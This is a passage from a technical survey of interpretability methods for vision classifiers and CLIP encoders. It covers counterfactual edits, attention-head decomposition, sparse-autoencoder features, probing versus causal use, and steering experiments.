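### Directions from a classifier's mistakes

The methods above start with a direction that describes an attribute and use the classifier to determine how far to move along it. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, derive the direction from the classifier's errors. They run the classifier on labelled photos that it hasn't seen. Then, for each class, they train a second, linear classifier on the photos' CLIP embeddings to separate the photos the first classifier got right from those it got wrong. The second classifier's weight vector points from hard cases to easy ones.

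Jain and colleagues' main example is a classifier of old and young faces, trained on photos that overrepresented old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the photos, but 89 per cent of those that the method flagged as likely errors. To name the direction without looking at photos, they subtract the embedding of "a photo of a person" from that of each more specific caption and choose the captions whose difference vectors lie furthest along the direction. For the age classifier, the chosen captions described gender.

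In another test, most examples of one subtype were removed from each of 20 groups of pictures; for instance, the aquatic mammals lost most of their beavers. The best caption named that subtype in 80 per cent of the groups.

The method also found a failure that nobody had planted. Among chest X-rays labelled as free of fluid around the lungs, it tended to flag those taken from front to back, a position doctors often use for patients too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38 per cent of the class but 60 per cent of those flagged, which suggests that the classifier partly judged health by how the X-ray was taken.

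To visualize a classifier's failure, Jain and colleagues rotate the embedding of a neutral caption towards the hard end of the direction and decode the result into an image. For cats, this produced white cats on grass, and a classifier trained on a small set of photos did worse on such pictures than on neutral ones. These directions are classifier weights, so they are reading directions, used here for writing. That doesn't seem to have harmed the results, since the decoded pictures matched the captions and the flagged photos.

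A classifier's mistakes can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut causes errors. If every old person in the labelled photos were a man, a classifier that judged age by gender would make few errors, so the method would have little to separate. Moving an embedding along a gender direction could still expose the shortcut, because the edit creates the missing combination, an old woman.

### When the editor won't make the picture

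Some newer methods have more difficulty creating rare combinations. C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), puts a concept layer inside the diffusion model. As the model removes noise, this layer estimates attributes such as whether the face is smiling or young, and a user can overwrite any of the estimates. C-VCE also restricts the edit to regions that affect the prediction. Its edits for smiling changed the pixels 31 per cent less than those from L-DVCE, a gradient-based method, and flipped the prediction nearly as often (97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent).

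The researchers then tried to add beards to women, who almost never have them in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the target prediction in 75 per cent of cases, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE did so in only 1 per cent. C-VCE's low rate is a serious limitation for explaining a classifier, because we need a picture of a woman with a beard to find out whether a gender classifier relies on beards. Oueslati and colleagues present the low rate as respect for the data, and C-VCE's pictures do look more natural. Its other edits also follow the correlations in CelebA. When used to make a woman look male, C-VCE kept the long hair and removed the make-up.

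*CLEAR* uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction that a noisy picture should move in to become realistic. The gradient of the classifier's score often points partly against this direction. If u is the push from the classifier and f the direction of the flow, CLEAR splits u into a part along f and a part at right angles to it. When the two conflict, it weakens only the part that opposes f:

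u′ = u_perpendicular + (1 − β)u_parallel

The factor β rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict gets stronger. CLEAR also copies the original pixels outside the region that a heatmap marks as relevant. On an age classifier, it changed every decision, and its edited pictures were closer to real photos, as measured by FID, than those of the ten or so other methods compared. It ran 2.5 times as fast as the best of those methods.

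CLEAR has no direction for hair, wrinkles or glasses. It shows one edited face, so the viewer has to work out which of the visible changes mattered. To choose the region to edit for age, CLEAR takes the 12 per cent of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, keeps the largest connected patch and adds a margin. A cue outside that region, such as a wrinkled neck, might never change even if the classifier responds to it.

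### Correcting a classifier with its own counterfactuals

An edited picture that exposes a shortcut can also serve as training data. Bender and Morik use a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Suppose an edit turns a blond woman into a man and the classifier changes its answer to "not blond". A teacher, who may be a person or a program, checks whether the hair is still blond. If it is, the procedure adds the picture to the training set with the label "blond"; otherwise it discards the picture. Retraining on many of the added pictures teaches the classifier not to base its answer on gender.

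Checking every picture by hand is slow: with 20 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edits for each direction, a person would have to judge 10,000 pictures. Because each of DiDAE's directions is meant to change one attribute, a person can instead label the 20 directions once and apply the labels to every edit. This works only if each direction changes nothing else. If the gender direction also darkens the hair, some pictures of brown-haired men will enter the training set labelled "blond" without anyone noticing.

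Bender and Morik measured the effect with average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for blond women, blond men, other women and other men. A classifier that used only gender would score 50, because it would get two of these groups right and two wrong. The linear head on OpenCLIP scored 55.0, so it had learned little besides the shortcut. Deleting the gender direction from the embeddings raised the score to 66.8, and retraining on edited pictures raised it to 72.3. On the squares, the scores were 73.4 at first, 87.6 after deletion and 92.4 after retraining.

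Accuracy improved less for the ResNet trained on faces, from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent. DFR, an established method that retrains only a network's last layer, reached 77.5 per cent. The share of valid flips was also a poor guide to how useful the edits were for retraining. On this network, SCE had 92.0 per cent valid flips and closed 23.4 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy, while ACE had only 26.5 per cent valid flips and closed 19.9 per cent of the gap. Bender and Morik report that DiDAE closed 20.4 per cent of the gap, but the figure calculated from their reported accuracies is about 16 per cent.

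Luo and colleagues also retrained classifiers on their counterfactual images. Before retraining, an age classifier kept its original decision for 20 per cent of edited faces after a short search. Afterwards, it did so for 97 per cent. Its accuracy on real photos hardly changed, from 86.1 to 86.3 per cent. The training and test images were made with the same kind of edit, so the large improvement mainly shows resistance to those edits. Jain and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class from captions for the hard cases, such as white cats on grass, and retrained the last layer of the classifier on them. This raised accuracy on similar real photos more than retraining on 100 generic pictures per class did.

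Bender and Morik argue that retraining worked better than deleting a direction because an encoder often stores the same information along several orthogonal directions. After the gender direction is deleted, a linear head can still learn gender from the others. An edited picture shows a different person, so all of these directions change together when the encoder processes it. Deletion can also discard some of the information about hair colour along with gender.

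The same redundancy complicates the explanations. The formula for boundary inversion moves the embedding along v alone, but the decoded picture's embedding may differ from the original along many directions. If the classifier changes its decision about that picture, the visible change caused the new decision, but the classifier may have responded to a direction other than v.

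## Tracing a direction back through the encoder

Edited pictures show how a classifier responds to an embedding, but not how the encoder produced that embedding. Many CLIP-style image encoders are vision transformers, and their design lets us split a score, such as a face's score along the age direction, into contributions from individual parts of the encoder.

### An embedding as a sum

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. It adds an extra "class token", whose final value becomes the embedding. In each layer, several attention heads first gather information from all the tokens, then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the tokens instead of replacing them, so the final class token is its starting value plus everything the layers added.

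A matrix P then converts the class token into an embedding. P is linear, so we can apply it to each term separately:

x = Pz₀ + Σₗ PAₗ + Σₗ PMₗ

Here z₀ is the starting class token, and Aₗ and Mₗ are what the attention and MLP steps of layer l add to it. The attention part splits further into one term for each head h and token i:

PAₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ, where cᵢₗₕ = αᵢₗₕ P Wₗₕ zᵢₗ

The vector zᵢₗ is token i as it enters layer l, Wₗₕ is a learned matrix in the head, and αᵢₗₕ is the head's weight on that token.

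Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this formula to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Taking the dot product of an age direction v with every term splits the projection score v·x in the same way. ViT-L-14, a large CLIP encoder, has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 attention terms. Summing their dot products with v by head gives each head's contribution to the score, and summing them by token gives the contribution of each position in the image.

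Most CLIP encoders also normalise the class token before applying P, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues calculate both numbers for each picture and include them in the terms, so the sum stays exact. But changing one head's contribution would also change the standard deviation, which would rescale every other term.

### Which layers contribute

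Gandelsman and colleagues measured how much a component matters using mean ablation, which replaces the component's contribution with its average over many images. Replacing all the MLP contributions lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three models. Replacing the contributions of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

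The MLPs and early layers can matter more than their share of this sum, which counts only what each component adds directly to the class token. Later layers also use what earlier ones have added to the other tokens. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, accounts for such indirect effects by following the path from each MLP neuron through the later attention heads to the embedding.

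In a smaller CLIP model, replacing the contributions of one layer's neurons along this path with their averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Fixing the neurons themselves at their average values cut it only to 52.3 per cent, because later layers could compensate for part of the loss. This "self-repair" means that an ablation can understate a component's normal role.

Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images and moved the embedding roughly along a single direction. That direction often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

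### Describing a head in words

A head's contribution lies in the same space as caption embeddings, so captions can help to describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Run many images through the encoder and collect one head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Take the dot product of each contribution with the embeddings of 3,498 short descriptions, which ChatGPT generated.
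3. Choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove that description's direction from the head's contributions and from the other descriptions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough descriptions.

Without step 4, the algorithm would tend to pick one near-synonym after another. The researchers projected each head in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 onto its own 60 descriptions and fixed everything else at its average. The model still reached 72.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3 per cent for the full model.

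Some heads have an obvious theme. The top five descriptions for one head are all shapes, and for another they are all letters. Age is less tidy. The top descriptions for head 2 in layer 21 mention a woman, a man, energetic children, dogs and a baby. Head 4 in layer 22 combines toddlers and a baby with dogs, sport and a waterfront. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.)

These descriptions can help remove a spurious attribute. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads that responded to location by fixing their outputs at their averages. For ViT-L-14, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Ablating ten random heads gave 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts.

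But many heads don't have a single theme. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label each head, then checked by hand whether the head's top five descriptions fitted the label. Across six CLIP models, the share of heads with at least three fitting descriptions ranged from 15 to 56 per cent, and was highest in the larger models. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that a model has far fewer heads than there are concepts, so each head has to encode several.

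The heads with clear themes seem to matter more. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, switched off the heads whose five descriptions all fitted their label. In one mid-sized model, this cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68 to 52 per cent, while switching off the heads with the least consistent descriptions cut it only to 65 per cent. One of the consistent heads, labelled "People", had descriptions that mentioned a young person, a woman and a man, so a head with a clear theme can still combine age with gender.

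### Looking for bias in individual heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make CLIP's guesses about people's occupations depend on gender or age. They used ViT-L-14 and 25,416 photos of people in 42 occupations, labelled by gender and age group. The model classified 78 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 per cent of the male doctors.

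They measured bias within each occupation by Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(m − 1)))

N is the number of photos, and m is the number of groups or of predicted occupations, whichever is smaller. χ² measures how far the predictions for each group differ from those expected if the group made no difference. V ranges from 0, when every group gets the same mix of predictions, to 1. The audit averages V over the occupations with statistically significant differences (19 for gender and 7 for age).

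To find suspect heads, the researchers averaged each head's contribution over all the photos of an occupation. They compared this average with the text embeddings of demographic terms, such as "Elderly" or "Woman", and of the occupation itself. A head became a suspect if its average matched one demographic group clearly better than any other and also had some similarity to the occupation. They then fixed the suspects at their average contributions and repeated the test with random heads from the same layers:

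| Heads fixed at their averages | Accuracy (%) | V |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Gender: 4 suspects | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Gender: 4 random heads | 64.16 | 0.381 |
| Age: none | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Age: 3 suspects | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Age: 3 random heads | 63.87 | 0.226 |

The ablation reduced gender bias by only 5 per cent overall, but by much more for doctors. The share of female doctors whom the model classified correctly rose from 13 to 30 per cent, and the share it classified as nurses fell from 78 to 55 per cent. Ablating one head in the last layer produced most of this change. The other three suspected heads included head 2 in layer 21, for which TextSpan had already listed the descriptions "a woman" and "a man". However, accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so the ablation partly moved the errors from doctors to nurses.

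The comparison with random heads is not entirely fair. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for choosing suspects, kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy, and reported V on the same photos. They did no such search for the random heads, so part of the small overall improvement could come from the selection. The change for doctors is probably too large for selection to explain all of it.

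Ablating the heads suspected of contributing to age bias had almost no effect. The largest age gap was among guards, where the model correctly classified 89 per cent of young guards and 45 per cent of older ones. The figure for older guards did not change after the ablation, though there were only 29 of them. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias is spread more widely through the model, but add that their method of ranking heads may not work well for age.

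A weakness in the ranking supports the second explanation. The ranking averages a head's contribution over everyone in an occupation, so it can miss a head that responds strongly to each person's age if the contributions for young and old people cancel out. The audit also measures how age affects guesses about occupation, not where the encoder gets its information about age.

The decomposition allows a more direct calculation. For each head and MLP, we could subtract its average contribution to the age score for young faces from its average for old faces. These differences would add up to the whole gap in average age score between the two groups. If a few heads accounted for most of the gap, they would be the main direct source of the age direction.

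### How much a feature affects a score

Sparse autoencoders provide smaller units than heads. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained one with 30,000 features on CLIP's final class token, and asked how much each feature contributes to the cosine y between an image and a caption. The obvious test is to set a feature's activation fₖ to zero and see how far y falls. Attribution patching estimates the result from the slope of y:

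y − y(without feature k) ≈ fₖ ∂y/∂fₖ

The advantage is speed, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once.

A quicker method, the logit lens, ignores the image and just takes the cosine between the feature's writing direction dₖ and the caption's embedding t. If we leave out the final normalisation and the matrix P, the two methods are related as follows:

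fₖ ∂y/∂fₖ = (fₖ / ‖x‖) (cos(dₖ, t) − y cos(dₖ, x))

Attribution therefore takes into account how active the feature is. It also subtracts a correction, because y depends only on the embedding's direction, and a feature that merely makes the embedding longer doesn't raise it. Suppose y is 0.25, the embedding has length one, and each feature's direction is at right angles to the rest of the embedding:

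| Feature | Activation | Logit lens | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.032 | −0.014 |

The logit lens gives the same value for A and B, although A has about ten times the effect. Feature C matches the caption slightly but lowers the score, because it pulls the embedding towards something the caption doesn't mention. The estimate for C is more than twice the exact value, because a slope describes small changes better than large ones.

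Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top ten features one by one and measuring how high the score stayed, so lower is better. Attribution patching got 16.8, the logit lens 20.0 and a random order more than 25. Multiplying the logit lens by the activation did about as well as attribution patching, so most of attribution patching's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from the activation. The logit lens did best when they ranked features by their average effect on random images instead of images of the class.

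They also looked for features that contributed far more than usual to a wrong match, and found more than 220 failures in CLIP. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from writing in the picture. Linear classifiers trained on the embeddings handled ambiguous names better than captions did, but relied more on spurious attributes.

### A classifier that relied on redness

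Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma, a type of skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background.

To check this without relying on the autoencoder, they doubled the red channel of the test photos. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The classifier had therefore learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The edit reddened both the lesion and its surroundings, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the background.

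To make the classifier less sensitive to redness, they retrained it on embeddings moved random distances along a redness direction. They computed this direction by subtracting the mean embedding of photos that activated the red feature weakly from the mean embedding of photos that activated it strongly. They used only photos without melanoma, to keep the diagnosis out of the direction. After retraining, extra redness lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

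### Where a feature fires and what causes it

Researchers often train autoencoders on patch tokens and then highlight the patches where a feature is most active. The highlighted patches can be misleading because attention mixes information from the whole image, so by the later layers a patch's token may contain a lot of information from elsewhere.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) named one CLIP feature "Despair" in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. In one picture, it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the cause was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Similarly, an age feature could be most active on a blank wall behind an elderly person.

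One method traces a feature's activation back through the network to find which parts of the image caused it. At each step, it divides the activation among the inputs that produced it, until every image patch has a share. To test the result, researchers started with a blank image and added patches back, largest shares first. The feature's activation generally recovered faster this way than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active.

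The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active far from their cause were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14 per cent of those in layer 22.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extends the method and describes a feature for the number three. The patches where the feature was most active had no obvious connection, but tracing it back led to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Tracing is especially useful for features of the class token, which has no position in the picture to highlight.

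The 2025 paper calls its explanations causal, while the follow-up more cautiously describes the insertion test as a proxy for whether the patches are sufficient. This caution is justified because a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the photos CLIP was trained on, and patches that are enough to activate a feature may not be necessary. If wrinkles and grey hair can each activate an age feature, adding back the wrinkles would restore the feature, but covering them in the original photo might change little.

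The same mixing affects the sum over tokens in the decomposition. The term for token i shows where a late head got its information, but an earlier layer may have moved that information there from another part of the picture. In practice, the token's position and the information's origin often match. Gandelsman and colleagues classified 75 per cent of pixels correctly when they used these terms to separate objects from their backgrounds.

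### Local and whole-picture features

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure how much a feature's position depends on its surroundings. They cut two overlapping crops from a picture, offset diagonally by one patch. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but they sit at different positions and have slightly different surroundings. They map where the feature is active within the overlap in each crop and calculate how far the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. The feature's score is the average distance over five pictures, as a share of the overlap's diagonal.

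Most features stayed on the same content in both crops, but 15 to 32 per cent of features in three CLIP encoders moved enough to count as depending on the wider picture. These were most active on "outlier" tokens, a few patches with unusually long vectors that other studies had linked to information about the whole image. These tokens often appear in plain background, which could explain why some features are active on a wall or floor unrelated to their meaning.

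The two groups also carry different information. In ViT-L-14, subtracting the local features roughly halved a linear probe's score for labelling the regions of a scene, while subtracting the wide-context features barely changed it.

The score can still misclassify a feature, because it measures whether the activation stays in place and not how much of the picture the feature depends on. Suppose a feature is active on wrinkled skin only when the rest of the picture also suggests an elderly person. Its activation would stay on the same skin in both crops, so the feature would count as local. Tracing the activation back to the original patches would be a better way to find its dependence on the rest of the picture.

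## Whether the model uses the direction

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Suppose someone claims that a classifier labelled a portrait "old" because the portrait's embedding lies far along an age direction. The evidence needed to support this depends on whether the claim is about a linear head that takes the embedding as input, the encoder that produced the embedding, or a separate classifier that never received the embedding.

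| Subject of the claim | What would have to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | The score depends on the embedding's position along the direction | The head's weights |
| Encoder | Later layers use a direction in an earlier layer to produce the embedding | Changes to vectors inside the encoder, followed by a run of the remaining layers |
| Separate classifier | The classifier responds to the attribute in the picture | The classifier's own output for edited pictures, or for real photos in which the attribute varies separately from others |

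### What algebra can settle

A step of length t along a direction v changes the score of a linear head with weights w by exactly t(w·v), as shown earlier, so no experiment is needed to measure the effect. But v may not be the right direction for the attribute. In the earlier brightness example, age moves embeddings along (1, 0), while the best weights for reading age are (1, −1). A head with weights (0, 1) responds only to brightness. Its score changes with a step along (1, −1) but not with a step along (1, 0), so anyone who tested it with the reading direction would wrongly conclude that it relies on age.

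Doumanoglou and colleagues combine a concept's reading direction, r, with its writing direction, s, to estimate how much the concept contributed to one prediction. For age and a linear head, the estimate is a product:

contribution of age = (w·s)(r·z)

Here s is the change in the embedding per unit of age, and r·z is the amount of age in the embedding. Doumanoglou and colleagues calculate such products for each patch of the image, which maps where the contribution comes from.

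If the writing direction s is the difference of means, here the mean embedding of old faces minus that of young faces, then w·s is exactly the head's average score for old faces minus its average score for young ones. It therefore measures a difference in scores on real photos, but that difference also includes the effects of glasses, hair and anything else that differs between the two groups.

When a linear probe only imitates a separate classifier, the algebra is exact for the probe and proves nothing about the classifier.

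### Readable but unused

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a blank grid, which it learned to do perfectly. They then copied a token's vector from the model's run on one picture into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed, a method called activation patching.

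In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from a single object's token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying such a token didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but copying one object's token from a picture of two objects into a picture of that object alone changed the answer from 1 to 2.

The result for the final layers follows partly from the network's design. If a classifier takes only the class token as input, the other tokens cannot affect its output after the last attention step. The same applies to CLIP encoders that take their embedding from the class token. A probe could predict age perfectly from the last layer's patch tokens even though those tokens no longer affect the embedding.

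The class token contained the count by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to it from the other tokens. A failed intervention in one layer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the information.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar mismatch in tiny language models. Probes could decode how deeply brackets were nested, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect. Blocking a single attention link, which identified the bracket at the top of the stack, made performance collapse.

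A direction can also be excellent for detecting a concept but poor for steering the model. De Senneville and colleagues compared two kinds of direction in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They got one kind by training a linear probe and the other by measuring how the model's answer would respond to tiny changes in the image tokens. To steer the model, they added the difference between two objects' directions to the tokens and checked whether the model then named the second object.

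| Source of the directions | Objects named correctly from four options (%) | Successful steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 86.8 | 9.7 |
| Model's own computation | 78.7 | 43.8 |

The model named 82.3 per cent of the objects correctly, fewer than the probe. The probe may therefore have used information that the model does not use, although training on the dataset's own labels also gave it an advantage.

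The probe's directions also had more side effects. In a test on yes-or-no attributes, the researchers set each method's strength so that it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Steering with the probe's directions changed the name the model gave the object in 16.8 per cent of cases, compared with 4.7 per cent for the directions from the model's computation.

The sparse-autoencoder features closest to a probe's direction may not be the ones the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this for a truthfulness probe in a language model, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Taking account of how active the features were helped them find more of those that affected the model's behaviour, but they still needed interventions to confirm which ones did.

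### Removing a direction

To remove an age direction v, we can set every embedding's projection score to the average, m:

z′ = z − (v·z − m)v

The score of a fixed linear head then changes by exactly −(v·z − m)(w·v). The result is harder to interpret when more layers follow or when someone retrains the head, because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, both equal to the person's age. A classifier head with weights (0, 1) relies entirely on age, but removing the direction (1, 0) doesn't change its score. Removing (0, 1) makes the score the same for every image, but a retrained head could still recover age from the first number. So a head can rely on an attribute without using a particular direction that encodes it, and removing a direction the head does use can leave the attribute in the embedding. This is probably why deleting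 DiDAE's gender direction removed only part of the classifier's shortcut.

Later components in an encoder can also compensate for a removal, as Gandelsman and colleagues found with CLIP's neurons. One remedy is to keep removing directions until no probe can detect the attribute. But each removal also discards other information, which makes it harder to tell whether a fall in accuracy is due to the loss of age information.

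In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested removal on a classifier that used CLIP to label celebrities as male or female. Hair colour was the spurious attribute. In each layer, they found the features that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. Doing this in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. The same procedure on ordinary neurons never raised it above 78.9 per cent.

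The effect was small. The reported percentages fit a group of 180 photos, and if that was the group's size, the best result was six more correct answers. The researchers also reported the best of several autoencoders for each layer, which favours the features over the neurons. Still, accuracy in the worst group rose in all 12 layers, so the blond features probably influenced some decisions.

Replacing CLIP's internal vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions can itself change the result. Qin and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent. When a test uses reconstructed vectors, the fair comparison is between reconstructions with and without the feature.

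### Steering and control directions

Steering is the reverse test. It increases an attribute inside the network and checks whether the output changes as expected.

Joseph and colleagues steered features of a CLIP encoder by setting one feature's activation to 150 on every patch, then compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. Their score for a feature is roughly the sum of the squared changes in probability. It is close to 1 if steering moves all the probability to one word, and close to 1/n if steering spreads it evenly over n words. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than about ten equally likely words.

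In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features counted as steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" feature was one of these, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Ordinary neurons were about as likely to be steerable, but the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Steering a sampled quarter of the features reached about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a sampled quarter of the neurons.

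These results show how a feature can affect the output, but not whether it does so for ordinary photos. Joseph and colleagues chose an activation of 150 because higher values made no further difference, not because photos produce that value. Little of the encoder's computation remains after the last layer, so this is also a weak test of whether the encoder uses the feature. A feature that fails the test might affect the output only together with others, or might represent something that none of the 5,000 words describes.

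Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, ran a more realistic test on a DINOv3 encoder that they had trained to recognise individual gorillas. They gave the encoder no labels for sex or age, but linear probes could detect both. On gorillas the probes had not seen, the probe for sex scored a random male above a random female 91 per cent of the time, and the probe for age scored a random adult above a random younger animal 89 per cent of the time.

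To test whether the encoder used this information, the researchers added the sex direction to every token in a middle layer and ran the remaining layers. They then found the five most similar photos of other gorillas. For 24 per cent of photos, the most common individual among the five changed from one of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Adding random directions of the same length caused this change for less than 4 per cent.

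Nolting and colleagues also checked whether the final embeddings still resembled those of real photos. They counted an embedding as degraded if the distance to its nearest neighbour exceeded the 99th percentile for unaltered photos. With the sex direction, under 1 per cent were degraded at the strength that gave the 24 per cent result.

Age was almost as readable, but steering changed many matches only at strengths that also degraded many embeddings. The encoder may still use age. Gorillas in the same age group formed tighter clusters, so an embedding had to move further to reach the other group. The researchers also steered with a probe's weights, which are a reading direction. A writing direction might have had more effect.

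Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given attribute's direction, so most random steps change nothing recognisable. A matched direction is a stricter control. The researcher computes it in the same way for a different attribute and scales it to an equally realistic step. For example, heatmaps for female gorillas often highlighted a nursing infant, so steering along a direction for "infant present" would help show whether the sex direction works partly because it contains that cue. For an age direction in portraits, useful controls would be directions for glasses, smiling and image quality.

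### Getting the right answer by an unusual route

A successful intervention may work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third number plus twice the second. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes from the third.

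With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the position along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the second run into the first changes the first run's hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third hidden number, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

The direction combines a part that varies with the input but can't affect the output with a second part that is normally constant but would change the output if it were moved. Something similar could happen with an age direction. Age might be readable only from a part of the embedding that the classifier doesn't use. If the direction also included a component that the classifier does use, steering along it would change the decision, even though differences in age between real photos never do.

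Makelov and colleagues found a likely case in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave something to", where the right next word is "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model treat the two names as if they were in the opposite order. When they replaced the layer's position along this direction with its position for a sentence with the names swapped, the model's preference for the right name fell by 46.7 per cent. It fell by only 13.5 per cent when they first removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output.

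For a direction in the residual stream, which every layer adds to, the corresponding reductions were 140.7 and 127.5 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. Further tests supported the view that the model normally uses this second direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test would reject correct explanations. In the tiny network, the direction of the third hidden number, (0, 0, 1), is clearly the right one. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, an increase of 0.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

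That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we scale the remainder to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, the full effect returns, but it also returns for the misleading direction. Without scaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, so it looks better than the correct one. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the correct direction in the tiny network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

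Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because they see the effects it describes as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. The GPT-2 intervention reversed the model's choice of name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a consistent partial shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer. They concede that the directions' roles in the tiny network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden numbers can make the "misleading" direction the one that carries the signal.

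Both sides accept that the GPT-2 direction can influence the output. The best evidence that the model doesn't normally use it comes from copying the layer's whole vector from the other sentence, which moved the preference 8 per cent the wrong way. The layer produces that vector for the other sentence, so copying it can't create an unnatural combination within the layer. A similar comparison would be useful in CLIP. If steering along an age direction in one component changes the embedding, copying that component's whole vector from an older person's photo should have a related effect.

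*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move internal vectors away from those that real inputs produce. This can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that are normally inactive. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell which has happened. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive for every ordinary test sentence. Switching these pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

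The distance between an altered vector and its nearest natural neighbour was a poor indicator of whether the alteration worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", successful alterations that relied on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than other successful ones. Nolting and colleagues measured distance at the encoder's output instead of at the altered layer. Their check can detect badly damaged embeddings, but a normal-looking embedding doesn't prove that the encoder produced it in the normal way.

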